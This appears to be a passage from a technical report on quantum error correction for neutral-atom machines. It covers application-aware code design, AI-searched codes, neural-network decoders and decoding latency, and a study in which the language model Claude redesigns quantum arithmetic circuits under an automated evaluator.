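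These figures depend on the state and the quantity being calculated. Klco and Savage assumed a smooth, bell-shaped distribution of field strengths and independent errors on the logical qubits. They also applied noise to a finished state and did not track errors through a long computation. For higher powers of the field, such as ⟨φ¹⁶⟩, the differences in importance between qubits largely disappear.

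The two physicists suggest an approach that could help with the fourth premise. A team would first run the full problem at low accuracy with every qubit equally protected, use the results to find the important qubits, and then redistribute the physical qubits. In a simulated particle collision, the strongest protection could follow the particles as they move. That is speculative, but the first run would at least provide data from a problem of the right size.

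(The word "hierarchical" has another meaning in this field. In *Hierarchical Quantum Error Correction with Hypergraph Product Code and Rotated Surface Code* (2025), it refers to putting one code inside another.)

Mixing different types of code in one machine may save more qubits. Stein, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *HetEC* that this could reduce the number of physical qubits by a factor of up to 6.42 for the same logical error rate, but make the computation take up to 3.43 times as long. If both figures applied to the same case, the number of qubits multiplied by the running time would fall by a factor of only 1.9. The extra time is a serious drawback for neutral atoms, which are already slow.

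On today's noisier machines, another reason to be selective is that the checks themselves introduce errors. *ECCentric* (2025), a comparison of error-correcting codes, concludes that applying error correction everywhere can do more harm than good.

### Fault tolerance for a particular circuit

Designers can also tailor the way a code performs its operations. They usually build a fault-tolerant version of each gate and then combine these into a circuit. *Tailoring Fault-Tolerance to Quantum Algorithms* (Chen and Rengaswamy, 2024) instead designs a fault-tolerant version of a whole circuit.

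The researchers chose Trotter circuits, which are used to build many quantum simulations. The forces in a molecule or material all act at once, but a quantum computer applies gates in sequence. A Trotter circuit divides time into short steps and applies one interaction after another within each step. Shorter steps bring the result closer to the real motion.

Each interaction becomes a standard sequence of controlled-NOT gates, a rotation of one qubit, and the same controlled-NOT gates in reverse. For k logical qubits, this takes 2k + 1 layers. Chen and Rengaswamy worked out what the complete sequence must do to each logical qubit, found a small physical circuit for each requirement and joined these circuits. The number of layers in the combined circuit grows only in proportion to k, which is the best possible scaling. Additional check qubits ensure that no single fault goes undetected.

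The method is far from producing a useful simulation. Its codes have distance 2, so they can detect an error but not correct it, and the machine would have to discard any run in which it detected one. The authors also fix the rotation at an angle that makes the whole circuit Clifford, so an ordinary computer could simulate it efficiently. Realistic simulations need smaller rotations, which require magic states. The authors present the work as a first step and hope to extend it to codes that correct errors.

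### Codesign

Sensitivities depend on how the programmer represents the problem and, as the airport example showed, on the choice of gates. Klco and Savage's saving comes from storing the field strength as a binary number, and other representations may spread the importance more evenly. A team that fixes the circuit before picking a code may therefore miss the best combination, which is the argument for designing the two together (codesign).

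QuEra says that good codesign cuts the resources for useful quantum computing "by orders of magnitude". That is plausible for codesign as a whole. IBM's high-rate code, for example, needs about a tenth as many physical qubits as the surface code, provided the hardware can supply the long-distance connections it requires. But most published estimates of the savings from unequal protection are in the tens of percent. If ASQC achieves a tenfold reduction, most of it will probably come from better codes and operations rather than from ignoring harmless errors.

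Some of these savings also conflict with each other. The best way to perform a logical gate on a neutral-atom machine is to slide one block of atoms over another, which works only if the blocks are the same size. A distance-11 surface code has 121 data atoms and a distance-5 code has 25, so a gate between them needs a slower method.

High-rate codes raise a similar problem, because when 580 logical qubits share one block, the designer can't give one of them fewer atoms. The designer may be able to sort the logical qubits into blocks with different levels of protection, but moving qubits between blocks would take time and add errors. It may also be possible to choose a code that guards more strongly against one type of error, as Yadav's team did. These tradeoffs are hard to balance by hand, which is a good reason to let a computer search for designs.

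### How AI searches for codes

A code is largely defined by its checks, and a search varies which qubits each check covers. A check on four of 25 qubits can be placed in 12,650 ways, so a code with 24 such checks has about 10⁹⁸ possible arrangements. Most are invalid, because a bit-flip check and a phase-flip check must share an even number of qubits, or measuring one would disturb the other.

Researchers usually reduce the search by repeating one pattern of checks across the whole code, as in IBM's code with 144 data qubits. An AI model can propose a pattern or alter an existing code step by step. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward whenever a change improves the score and gradually learns which changes tend to help.

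The evaluator, the program that checks and scores each design, can apply quick tests first:

1. It confirms that the checks are compatible and counts the logical qubits, which takes simple algebra.
2. It estimates the code distance. Finding the exact value is very hard for large codes, so researchers often know only an upper limit.
3. It simulates noise, runs a decoder and counts the logical errors.
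4. It estimates the cost on real hardware, such as the number of times the atoms must move.

An application-aware search would add the sensitivities to this score, so that a logical error counts in proportion to the damage it does to the scientific answer. The evaluator must be accurate, because the search will favour designs whose flaws the evaluator leaves out. For example, if the simulation ignores errors that occur while atoms wait, the search may favour codes whose checks take too long. The best designs are also the hardest to score, since their logical errors are too rare to show up in a direct simulation.

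A high score doesn't make a code ready to use either. Quantinuum, the trapped-ion company, points out that after finding a code, researchers still have to work out how to perform gates with it and how to identify and correct faults.

Machine-designed error correction dates back to at least 2017, when *QVECTOR* proposed a hardware-aware method that adjusts the encoding and recovery circuits to suit a quantum device's particular noise, using measurements from that device. In 2025 Austin Yubo He and Zi-Wen Liu used reinforcement learning to redesign codes so that each check involves at most six qubits. Their codes needed 10 to 100 times fewer physical qubits than earlier codes with checks of that size. This gain is much larger than those from unequal protection and does not depend on a particular application.

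The code with 580 logical qubits came from a search limited to easy movements of the atoms. This shows how much a well-chosen restriction can help, whether or not AI makes the proposals.

Other Genesis Mission teams are working on the same problem. Xiaodi Wu, a senior investigator at the Institute for Robust Quantum Simulation (RQS), has joined the Virginia Tech-led project, which aims to design more efficient codes with AI (RQS, 2026, *RQS Senior Investigator Joins DOE Initiative to Advance AI for Quantum Computing*). BlueQubit, a quantum software company, and its partners have grants totalling $1.5 million (Tepanyan, 2026, *BlueQubit and Partners Awarded $1.5M in DOE Genesis Mission Grants*). The partners include Microsoft and Sandia, which is also part of ASQC. Both announcements date from July 2026, so it is too early to expect much from either effort.

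A group that includes Lukin designed Harvard's tricycle codes using algebra, with no reported help from AI. The codes, introduced in 2025, extend the mathematics of "bicycle" codes, the family that includes IBM's code. They allow a three-qubit logical gate, closely related to the Toffoli gate, between three blocks. A machine could use this gate to produce many magic states at once. The codes suit a kind of operation that many algorithms need rather than one particular scientific problem.

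### Which methods ASQC has chosen

According to Sweet, ASQC plans to use AI both to learn which errors matter and to design codes and decoders. The team does not appear to have announced which codes or search methods it will use. It has not publicly adopted hierarchical error correction or Chen and Rengaswamy's approach to Trotter circuits, although both fit its aims. Tricycle codes and the high-rate codes for movable atoms are natural starting points, because Lukin and other Harvard researchers helped develop them.

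## Decoders that learn from data

ASQC plans to use AI to design decoders as well as codes. Many combinations of errors can fit the same syndrome, so a decoder's output depends on the probability it assigns to each combination.

Take a repetition code of three ordinary bits. The first two bits each flip 30% of the time, and the third flips only 1% of the time. Suppose the checks show that bits 1 and 2 agree but bits 2 and 3 differ. Two explanations fit:

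- Only bit 3 flipped, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.0049.
- Bits 1 and 2 both flipped, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.0891.

A decoder that treats all three bits as equally noisy identifies bit 3 as the error, because under that assumption one flip is more likely than two. With the real error rates, the double flip is 18 times more likely. On the same hardware, across all possible syndromes, the equal-noise decoder gets the stored bit wrong 9.4% of the time, compared with 1.0% for a decoder that uses the real rates.

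A quantum decoder needs to find the logical outcome with the highest total probability, not the exact errors, because different errors can have the same effect on the logical qubit. Suppose one error pattern, with probability 0.4%, would flip the logical qubit, and three others, with probability 0.2% each, would not. The flip pattern is the most likely single pattern, but "no flip" is the better answer because its three patterns total 0.6%.

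Adding up these probabilities exactly is impractical for large codes. A block of 500 logical qubits, for example, has about 10¹⁵⁰ logical outcomes (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Fast and accurate neural triage decoding of ultra-high-rate quantum LDPC codes*). Even finding the single most likely error is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Practical decoders therefore give up some accuracy, some speed or both.

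### Standard decoders

The usual decoder for surface codes is minimum-weight matching. A chain of errors changes the checks at its two ends, so the decoder pairs up the changed checks and looks for the most likely set of chains between them. Each possible error has a weight of ln((1 − p)/p), where p is its probability, and the decoder picks the set with the lowest total weight. In the three-bit example the weights are 0.85, 0.85 and 4.60, so the decoder flips the first two bits, which total 1.69, rather than the third.

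Matching is fast, but it works only when each error changes at most two checks. In high-rate codes a single error often changes more.

Belief propagation can handle those codes. The program estimates the chance that each qubit has an error and repeatedly updates the estimate using the nearby checks. This works very well for ordinary data, but it can fail on quantum codes when two repairs are equally good. For example, flips on qubits 1 and 2 may give the same syndrome as flips on qubits 3 and 4. Either repair would work, but belief propagation gives all four qubits a 50% chance of error and may never settle on one pair. A second program, ordered-statistics decoding, can then choose a repair, but this takes more time.

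Most-likely-error search treats decoding as an optimisation problem and solves it exactly to find the single most likely error. It is very accurate, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with problem size.

The choice of decoder can matter as much as a sizeable improvement in hardware. *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gu, Bonilla Ataides et al., 2026) compared decoders on simulated surface codes with a physical error rate of 0.2%. The suppression factor was 5.0 with basic matching, 7.8 with a version that accounts for links between bit flips and phase flips, and 9.1 with Tesseract, a near-optimal search program that can take a second per run.

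### What happens when decoding is too slow

The machine can run Clifford gates without waiting for the decoder, because software can record the errors and adjust later results. But a T gate made with a magic state has to wait, because its last step depends on a decoded measurement. In the meantime, the machine has to keep running checks to protect the data, and these produce more syndromes to decode.

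Suppose a machine completes a round of checks every microsecond, its decoder takes 1.5 microseconds per round, and 1,000 rounds are waiting at the first T gate. Decoding them takes 1.5 milliseconds, during which the machine produces another 1,500 rounds. If the next T gate follows immediately, it waits 2.25 milliseconds. Each wait is 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the 20th lasts 3.3 seconds and the 40th about three hours. If the decoder took only half a microsecond per round, the waits would shrink.

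Extra processors can clear the backlog by decoding different blocks of rounds at the same time. But the time needed to decode a single block still limits how fast an algorithm can run, as Chamberland, Olle and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for surface codes*. A decoder therefore needs both high throughput (the number of rounds it handles per second) and low latency (the delay before each answer).

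Neutral atoms make both requirements easier to meet. Superconducting chips need about a microsecond per round, while *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* gives a target of 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds for atoms. That leaves time for more accurate decoders, though it doesn't make up for the slower computation.

Reading out the atoms uses up part of that time. In *An Architecture for Real-Time Quantum Error Correction with Neutral Atoms*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a system that connects a camera to a neural-network decoder. For a distance-7 surface code, it produced an answer 0.76 milliseconds after the camera's exposure ended. Just over half of that delay came from reading the image and moving data. The researchers used simulated syndromes and did not send corrections to any atoms, so they have tested the parts of the system but not the complete loop.

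### Decoding logical qubits together

Gates between logical qubits make decoding harder, but they also provide useful information. A transversal controlled-NOT copies bit flips from the control block to the target block, and phase flips in the other direction. If an atom in the control block flips before the gate, its partner in the target block ends up flipped too. Separate decoders for the two blocks would treat these flips as unrelated errors, but a correlated decoder, which uses data from both blocks, can trace them to a single error.

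Cain, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated decoding of logical algorithms with transversal gates*, tested this in simulations with perfect checks. When all the errors occurred before the gate, the threshold was 10.1% with correlated decoding and 4.9% with separate matching. When all the errors occurred after the gate, the gate had no errors to copy and the thresholds were equal.

Correlated decoding also reduces the number of check rounds needed per gate, which is normally about equal to the code distance. With transversal gates, later checks on either block can expose a wrong result from an earlier round. Cain's team simulated long Clifford circuits on four surface codes with a physical error rate of 0.1%. The most efficient design used one round for every four layers of controlled-NOT gates with most-likely-error search, or one round per layer with a faster, less accurate decoder.

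Magic states seemed to rule out this saving, because the decoder has to choose a measurement result before the later checks are available, and those checks might support the opposite result after the machine has acted on the first. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues found a way to avoid this problem in *Algorithmic Fault Tolerance for Fast Quantum Computing* (2024). A bit flip does not change a logical qubit that starts in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, since swapping 0 and 1 gives the same state. The software can therefore interpret the later measurements as if such flips had happened at the start, and choose the flips so that those measurements agree with the result the machine has already used.

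The researchers proved that one round of checks per operation is then enough for the logical error rate to fall exponentially as code distance increases. They call this algorithmic fault tolerance because it protects the result of the whole algorithm, even when individual operations would not be fault-tolerant on their own.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *QuEra Says 2025 Is Turning Point In Neutral Atoms* reported QuEra's claim that the method makes algorithms run 10 to 100 times faster. The claimed speedup comes from this reduction in rounds, which is by a factor of roughly the code distance, so a distance-25 code would need one round per operation instead of 25. The speedup is relative to the standard method on similar hardware, not to a superconducting computer.

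The proof assumes a most-likely-error decoder and fast classical computing, which currently conflict. At the Harvard machine's 4.45 milliseconds per round, 25 rounds take 111 milliseconds. If decoding were instant, using one round would make the operation 25 times faster. If the operation had to wait 100 milliseconds for the decoder, it would be only twice as fast, taking 104 milliseconds instead of 211. Only operations that depend on a decoded result have to wait, so the speedup for a whole algorithm would be larger. Zhou and colleagues accept that slow decoding may require extra rounds, but still expect a significant saving.

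Correlated decoding could also become too large a task, since every gate links more data together. *Bounded decoding complexity in transversal circuits with magic state injection* (2026) reports simulations of random circuits in which the decoder handled measurements in order, committed to each answer and dropped the data it had already used. With this method, the average size of the decoding problem levelled off instead of growing with the circuit, and very large problems were exponentially rare.

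### How a neural network learns to decode

A learned decoder does most of its computing in advance, when researchers train a neural network on many examples. The trained network then needs only a fixed amount of calculation for each new syndrome.

The Harvard paper *Neural Decoders for Universal Quantum Algorithms* (Bonilla Ataides, Gu, Yelin and Lukin, 2025) describes a neural-network decoder for whole algorithms. The network's input includes the check results, the circuit's gates, the code's type and distance, and an estimate of the noise. A version for machines that can detect atom loss also uses data on which atoms are missing.

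The network represents each check by a list of 384 numbers and updates the list after each layer of the circuit:

1. It adds the newest result from that check.
2. It combines information from neighbouring checks. On a surface code it applies the same small calculation at every point of the grid, an operation known as a convolution.
3. It combines information from different logical qubits through attention, the mechanism behind modern language models, which learns how much weight to give each source.

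Finally, the network gives the probability that each logical qubit has flipped. If the probability is above 50%, the software reverses that qubit's result. The researchers found from the attention weights that the network began to combine data from two logical qubits after a gate made them interact.

The training examples come from simulation. A program generates a random circuit, adds random errors and records both the syndromes and whether each logical qubit flipped. Training then adjusts the network's 13.6 million parameters to make its predictions more accurate. Because the program needs to track only the errors, not the full quantum state, it can produce examples even for circuits that ordinary computers cannot simulate in full.

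Researchers can then fine-tune the network on data from a real machine, which may contain noise that the simulation left out. They prepare a known logical state, run the checks and measure the state at the end to tell whether it flipped. Most of the training uses simulated data because machine time is scarce.

Google's AlphaQubit showed in 2024 that this approach worked on real hardware. According to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026), it raised the suppression factor on Google's data from 2.04 with correlated matching to 2.18 ± 0.09. It took about 24 microseconds per round, far too slow for Google's chip. In *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*, Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025) brought the time below one microsecond for surface codes up to distance 11 and colour codes up to distance 9.

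### Decoders from ASQC's partners

In 2025, NVIDIA and QuEra announced a transformer-based decoder for magic state distillation that works on five logical qubits, each made of seven atoms. NVIDIA reports that it beat most-likely-error search when the team kept most of the runs. A learned decoder can beat the search because the search finds the most likely error, which may not belong to the most likely logical outcome. NVIDIA's decoder took less than a millisecond, while the search took tens of milliseconds. For a distance-5 version with 85 atoms, the search took more than 100 milliseconds.

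The Harvard algorithm decoder extends methods the team used in the 448-atom experiment. It is nearly as accurate as most-likely-error search on random circuits that were not in its training data. But it takes 27 milliseconds per gate when it decodes one run at a time, about six times as long as a round of checks on the Harvard machine. Decoding 256 runs together reduces the average to about 0.1 milliseconds. That helps when researchers analyse an experiment afterwards, but not when a gate depends on the decoder's result. The decoder's developers expect specialised chips to shorten the delay.

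In April 2026, Gu and the same three Harvard colleagues presented a faster decoder called Cascade. It uses convolutions instead of attention and handles stored logical qubits rather than full algorithms. The table compares the main results.

| Decoder | Code and distance | Noise | Baseline | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and QuEra | Five 7-atom colour codes, distance 3 | Simulated for training; QuEra data for validation | Most-likely-error search | Better when most runs are kept | Under 1 ms |
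| Harvard algorithm decoder | Four surface codes, distances 3, 5 and 7 | Simulated, 0.3% per two-qubit gate | Most-likely-error search | Nearly equal | 27 ms per gate |
| Cascade | IBM's code with 144 data qubits, distance 12 | Simulated, 0.1% per operation | Relay, an improved belief propagation | About 17 times fewer logical errors | About 0.04 ms per round |
| Cascade | Surface code, distance 15 | Simulated, 0.2% per operation | Matching at distance 19 | Equal, at 1 in a billion | About 0.04 ms per round |

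In the last row, Cascade allows a distance-15 surface code to replace a distance-19 code, which reduces the number of physical qubits from 721 to 449, or by 38%. This reduction is similar to the one Klco and Savage estimated from unequal protection, and it doesn't depend on the scientific problem.

Cascade also showed that some codes perform better than their distance suggests. The usual scaling rule assumes that the smallest harmful combinations of errors cause most failures, which for IBM's code would make the logical error rate proportional to about p⁶. With Cascade, it was proportional to about p¹¹ at moderate noise. The smallest harmful combinations are so few that larger ones cause most failures, and the larger ones become rare much faster as the hardware improves. Halving p would therefore cut the logical error rate by a factor of about 2,000 instead of 64. At very low noise, the smallest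 combinations cause most failures and the usual rule applies. Less accurate decoders hide the effect because they fail on many small, correctable combinations.

The network's confidence estimates can also be used to decide which runs to discard. In a simulation of a smaller IBM code at high noise, the team reached an error rate of about 0.2% by discarding 5% of the runs, while an earlier method had to discard 95% to do as well. Discarding fewer runs could save a lot of time in preparing magic states.

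Cascade's speed suits neutral atoms. It takes 40 microseconds per round, which is about 40 times too slow for a typical superconducting chip but roughly 100 times faster than the Harvard machine's checks. Its throughput advantages of 3,000 times or more over other decoders are less meaningful, because the team ran Cascade on a powerful graphics processor and the others on a single thread of an ordinary processor.

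Codes with hundreds of logical qubits per block are harder to decode. Hu and colleagues tested a network as a decoder for the code with 580 logical qubits that Zhao's team had proposed for atom arrays. The decoder makes a quick first guess, reruns the network on whatever the guess doesn't explain, and uses a longer search only for the few cases that remain. At a physical error rate of 1.5%, the best conventional decoder in the comparison made about 3.5 times as many logical errors. The new decoder averaged 12.3 milliseconds for eight rounds, compared with 349 milliseconds for the conventional one. But the simulation left out errors in the gates that perform the checks. The timing is also an average over batches of 64 runs, and the researchers say they still have to measure the delay for a single run.

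### NVIDIA's pre-decoders

NVIDIA has also developed decoders that leave part of the work to conventional software. Its pre-decoder, a small convolutional network, corrects the easy, local errors and passes the rest to a matching program. This saves time because, as Chamberland and colleagues estimate, the time matching takes grows with the cube of the fraction of checks that have changed.

For a distance-13 surface code with a physical error rate of 0.3%, NVIDIA reports that its more accurate model made decoding 2.25 times faster than matching alone and reduced logical errors by a factor of 1.53. The model and matching together took 2.33 microseconds per round. The gain is much larger for colour codes, where conventional decoders are weaker. At distance 31 and the same physical error rate, the pre-decoder cut logical errors by a factor of 348 and ran 7.3 times faster, according to Quantum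 Computing Report's *NVIDIA Launches Open Ising Decoder Architecture*. Colour codes make Clifford gates easier, so better decoding could make these codes more practical for ASQC.

NVIDIA has released the surface-code models and the software for training them, so other researchers can adapt them to their own machines. It also offers a model that helps calibrate quantum hardware. Its Boston research centre, which Harrigan describes in *NVIDIA Accelerated Quantum Research Center to Bring Quantum Computing Closer*, was designed around 576 graphics processors, with faster decoding as a key goal. Harvard, MIT and QuEra were among the partners named at its launch. The most obvious things NVIDIA could contribute to ASQC are computing power and decoder software.

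### Decoding only what the answer needs

The Harvard algorithm paper includes an early example of fitting a decoder to a problem. The researchers studied cluster states, which are grids of logical qubits entangled with their neighbours. Only certain combinations of measurements matter in these circuits, and an error can affect only nearby combinations. They therefore replaced attention across the whole grid with a small convolution, which made decoding up to 1,000 times faster.

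A network trained on grids of up to 10 × 10 logical qubits also worked on grids of 20 × 20. ASQC needs decoders that work on problems larger than their training examples, but cluster states are a favourable case because errors stay local however large the grid becomes.

### Objections to learned decoders

Training may take too much computation for large codes. Both NVIDIA and Bonilla Ataides and colleagues warn that the number of training examples has grown exponentially with code distance. NVIDIA's distance-3 decoder took an hour to train on 42 processors. A better design may avoid much of this growth. Cascade's largest model, for a distance-19 surface code, took about 200 processor-hours on a newer chip, partly because the network learns one set of rules and applies it everywhere in the code. NVIDIA also trained a pre-decoder on blocks of size 13 and used it on a larger code, at distance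 31. It is still unclear whether training will be manageable for full algorithms, for which the Harvard team has measured accuracy only up to distance 7.

The noise in a real machine also changes over time, so a trained network could soon be out of date. Hu and colleagues tested how much their network depended on accurate noise estimates by randomly changing each estimate, typically by about half its value. The network's logical error rate changed by only 1% or 2%, while the error rates of conventional decoders rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

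This is encouraging but does not fully answer the objection. The test changed only the estimates and kept the physical noise the same. The researchers had also trained the network at a single error rate, so it may have learned to give the estimates little weight. That would make it robust to bad estimates but unable to benefit from good ones, and the three-bit example shows how much good ones can help. Chamberland and colleagues instead use a network to estimate the current noise from the syndromes. In simulations, matching with these estimates was about as accurate as matching with the true noise model, and sometimes more accurate.

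Rare failures are difficult to learn because they hardly ever appear in the training data. If a logical qubit fails once in 10 billion rounds, a few hundred million realistic examples may contain no failures. Gu and colleagues therefore trained Cascade at high noise, where failures are common, and then tested it at lower noise. It remained accurate as the logical error rate fell by seven orders of magnitude. Hu's team kept a "mistake bank" of examples that their network got wrong and retrained the network on them until it reliably got them right.

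Both methods help only with errors that the simulation includes, so neither would prepare a network for something like the unexplained bursts of errors on Google's chip. Fine-tuning on real data might not help much either, because such events are too rare to provide many examples.

Learned decoders also lack guarantees. Matching provably corrects every combination of errors up to a certain size, whereas a neural network could fail on some simple combination. If it did, the logical error rate would stop falling at some point, however much the hardware improved. Cascade showed no sign of this down to about 2 errors in 100 billion. That is well below the 1 in a billion that QuEra wants for Libra's successor, but the largest algorithms need about 1 in a quadrillion. Direct simulation can't measure failures that rare, so a decoder for those algorithms would need either a mathematical proof or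 a reliable way to search for simple combinations that it fails to correct.

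## Quantum circuits designed by language models

Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) had Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic language model, redesign eight circuits that quantum algorithms use. Their paper, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, is the most direct evidence that members of the ASQC team can use AI for quantum design, though it covers circuits rather than codes. Two of its four authors, Yelin and Lukin, belong to ASQC.

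The tasks came from numerical computation, chemistry, optimisation, quantum simulation and number theory. In seven of them, Claude's circuits needed fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best published designs. In the eighth, Claude found a new kind of circuit with a better trade-off between qubits and Toffoli gates.

The searches for circuits and codes both use an AI model to propose designs and an evaluator to check and score them, though success with circuits does not prove that the method will find good codes.

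### Why arithmetic is expensive

Many quantum algorithms use most of their gates to compute ordinary functions, such as multiplication, square roots and table lookups. A conventional computer does this easily, but a quantum computer has to do it on a superposition of inputs, which imposes two restrictions.

A quantum computer cannot check an intermediate value and skip the steps it doesn't need, because different parts of the superposition may need different steps. If a program takes 100 gates for even numbers and 300 for odd ones, the quantum circuit has to contain all 400.

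The calculation must also be reversible, which many ordinary operations are not. For example, the AND of two bits is 1 only if both are 1, so a result of 0 could come from 00, 01 or 10. A Toffoli gate solves this by keeping both inputs and flipping a third qubit if they are both 1. However, this makes intermediate results accumulate on extra "scratch" qubits.

The circuit can't simply abandon those qubits. A Hadamard gate normally turns (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 back into |0⟩. If a scratch qubit still holds the first qubit's value, the pair is in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, and a Hadamard gate on the first qubit gives

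(|00⟩ + |10⟩ + |01⟩ − |11⟩)/2

The two contributions in which the first qubit is 1 have opposite signs, but they no longer cancel because the scratch qubit is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so measuring the first qubit gives a random result. Leftover scratch values can therefore prevent the interference that a quantum algorithm depends on.

To prevent this, the circuit erases scratch values by running the steps that produced them in reverse, a process called uncomputation. Suppose it needs the AND of three bits, a, b and c:

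1. A Toffoli gate writes "a AND b" onto a scratch qubit.
2. Another Toffoli combines the scratch qubit with c and writes the answer onto an output qubit.
3. A repeat of step 1 returns the scratch qubit to 0.

An ordinary program would stop after two steps. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of step 3 that needs no Toffoli gate. It applies a Hadamard gate to the scratch qubit and then measures it. Half the time the measurement leaves a phase error, which a controlled-Z gate repairs. The method is worthwhile only when the repair needs few resources.

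In longer calculations, the designer has to either keep an intermediate value, which occupies qubits, or erase it and compute it again later, which takes more gates. *Reqomp* (2024), a method from ETH Zurich, makes this choice automatically for a given circuit and a limited number of qubits.

### Why the score is Toffolis times qubits

Toffoli gates account for most of the resources needed because each one uses up magic states. In *Efficient magic state factories with a catalyzed |CCZ⟩ to 2|T⟩ transformation*, Gidney and Fowler designed a surface-code "factory" that makes one suitable state every 5.5d rounds of checks at code distance d. It measures 12d by 6d, 72 times the area of a d-by-d logical qubit.

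At distance 21, one factory would take about 116 rounds per Toffoli. A million Toffolis would then take about two minutes at the speed of Google's chip, but six days at the Harvard machine's 4.45 milliseconds per round. Several factories could share the work, and cultivation would take fewer resources.

The number of qubits matters too, because every logical qubit needs error correction for as long as it holds data. The evaluator calculates a circuit's score by multiplying the number of Toffoli gates by the largest number of qubits in use at once, according to 林 (2026), in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, a Chinese-language article that draws on the team's public code. A lower score is better.

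A circuit with 1 million Toffolis and 1,000 qubits scores 1 billion. One with 3 million Toffolis and 500 qubits scores 1.5 billion, which is worse, but it may be the only one that fits on a small machine. Neutral-atom computers have many qubits but run slowly, so ASQC might prefer a design with fewer Toffolis even if its score is no better.

### How the search works

The search repeats a short cycle:

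1. The researchers describe the task in plain language.
2. Claude writes a Python program that builds a circuit.
3. The evaluator runs the circuit on sample inputs. It checks the answer, the phase and whether every scratch qubit has returned to 0.
4. The evaluator counts the Toffolis and qubits, then returns a score or a description of the errors.
5. The search keeps promising designs, and Claude tries to improve on them in the next round.

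Gu and colleagues call the method evolutionary because good designs survive and give rise to new ones. The search follows several approaches at once, which makes it less likely to get stuck on a mediocre idea. It ran for about 53 hours on the number-theory task. The researchers gave the initial instructions and occasionally asked Claude to explore more widely.

Older automatic optimisers make only changes known to preserve what the circuit does, such as removing two gates that cancel. This guarantees a correct result but keeps the same algorithm. Claude could replace the algorithm because the evaluator would catch most mistakes afterwards.

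Language models produce much smaller improvements when they have little room to change the method. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (2026) describes a search for better settings and procedures for an existing kind of optimiser. The search mostly matched earlier results on a set of standard circuits. One of its better results was for a circuit that earlier optimisers had already reduced from 1,019 T gates to 639. The search reduced the count to 631, a further drop of just over 1%.

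### A twelvefold saving in a decoding circuit

One of Claude's largest gains was in a circuit for decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), a quantum algorithm that turns an optimisation problem into a decoding problem. The best earlier circuit needed 5.1 million Toffoli gates, and Claude's needs about 440,000. DQI's decoder runs on the quantum computer as part of the calculation, unlike the decoders that correct hardware errors.

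The Russian-language article *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами* (Antipov, 2026) explains where the saving came from. The earlier circuit used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a method of repeated division whose sequence of steps depends on the input, so the circuit had to allow for every possible sequence. Claude switched to the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which repeats similar steps a fixed number of times. Both algorithms are decades old, so the main advance was recognising which one suits a quantum computer and adapting it.

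Claude also saved qubits by ignoring rare cases. It ran 403 million simulations and found that the circuit almost never needs to store more than one unusually large intermediate value. The final design reserves 19 qubits for this instead of the hundreds the worst case would require. About one run in 10,000 needs more space and fails, which the task's rules allow.

### The 17-fold saving

The 17-fold saving that press coverage of the paper often mentions comes from the eighth task, adding two points on an elliptic curve. Most of the work in this task is modular inversion, which is division in a number system that wraps around. If numbers wrap around at 7, for example, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

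Conventional computers can find inverses with a method called divsteps, which Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published in 2019. It repeats a short step many times, and each step takes one of several branches depending on the current numbers. To run the steps backwards, a quantum circuit needs information about which branch each one took, but recording every branch uses too many qubits.

Claude found that the circuit can work out some of the choices from the numbers it still has. As an analogy, suppose a step either adds 10 to a single-digit number or leaves it alone. If the result is 13, the step must have added 10, so the circuit doesn't need to record that choice. Working out a choice in the real circuit requires gates, so Claude's design does this where it takes few gates and records the other choices.

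One version needs 17 times fewer Toffoli gates than the published design with the fewest qubits, but 12% more qubits, which makes its combined score about 15 times better. However, the designers of the earlier circuit had used more gates to save qubits, so comparing gate counts favors the new version. Another published design has a better combined score than that earlier circuit, so the improvement over the best earlier work is smaller.

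The team's public documentation gives no single baseline or improvement factor for this task. The paper's abstract is worded more carefully than the headlines, and describes a substantial improvement in the trade-off between Toffoli gates and qubits.

### What sampled tests can miss

According to Khattar and colleagues, checking an arbitrary quantum circuit on an ordinary computer becomes impractical above about 40 qubits. The evaluator avoids this problem by accepting only circuits that turn each ordinary input into a single output, possibly with a change of phase, so a conventional program can follow one input at a time. If the circuit handles every ordinary input correctly, including the phase and the scratch qubits, it also handles superpositions correctly.

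The evaluator can try every input for small circuits. A 25-bit number has about 34 million possible values, but a 256-bit number has about 10⁷⁷, so the test for the elliptic-curve circuit uses 100,000 random samples and allows up to 20 failures, or 0.02%. A circuit that failed on 0.03% of inputs would have about a 4% chance of passing.

Khattar's team uses a stricter standard, under which a bad circuit would pass by luck less than once in 10³⁸ attempts. By that standard, 10,240 tests without a failure show that the circuit fails on less than 1% of inputs, and 102,400 show that it fails on less than 0.1%. This caution is sensible when an AI model can submit thousands of designs, because each one is another chance for a bad circuit to pass by luck.

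A low failure rate can still have a larger effect on a superposition. If a circuit fails on a fraction ε of the inputs, the probability of any later measurement result can change by up to

2√ε

The bound is 6.3 percentage points for ε = 0.1% and 2 points for a failure rate of one in 10,000, like that of the DQI circuit. These are worst cases, but errors can add up when an algorithm uses the same circuit many times. Ten uses at 6.3 points each could change a probability by as much as 63 points. Because the bound is proportional to the square root of ε, reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many tests.

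The bound also assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones the algorithm will use. Suppose a circuit for 64-bit numbers fails whenever the number is below a million. Random tests would almost certainly miss the fault, since only about one 64-bit number in 18 trillion is that small, but an algorithm that works mostly with such numbers would fail constantly.

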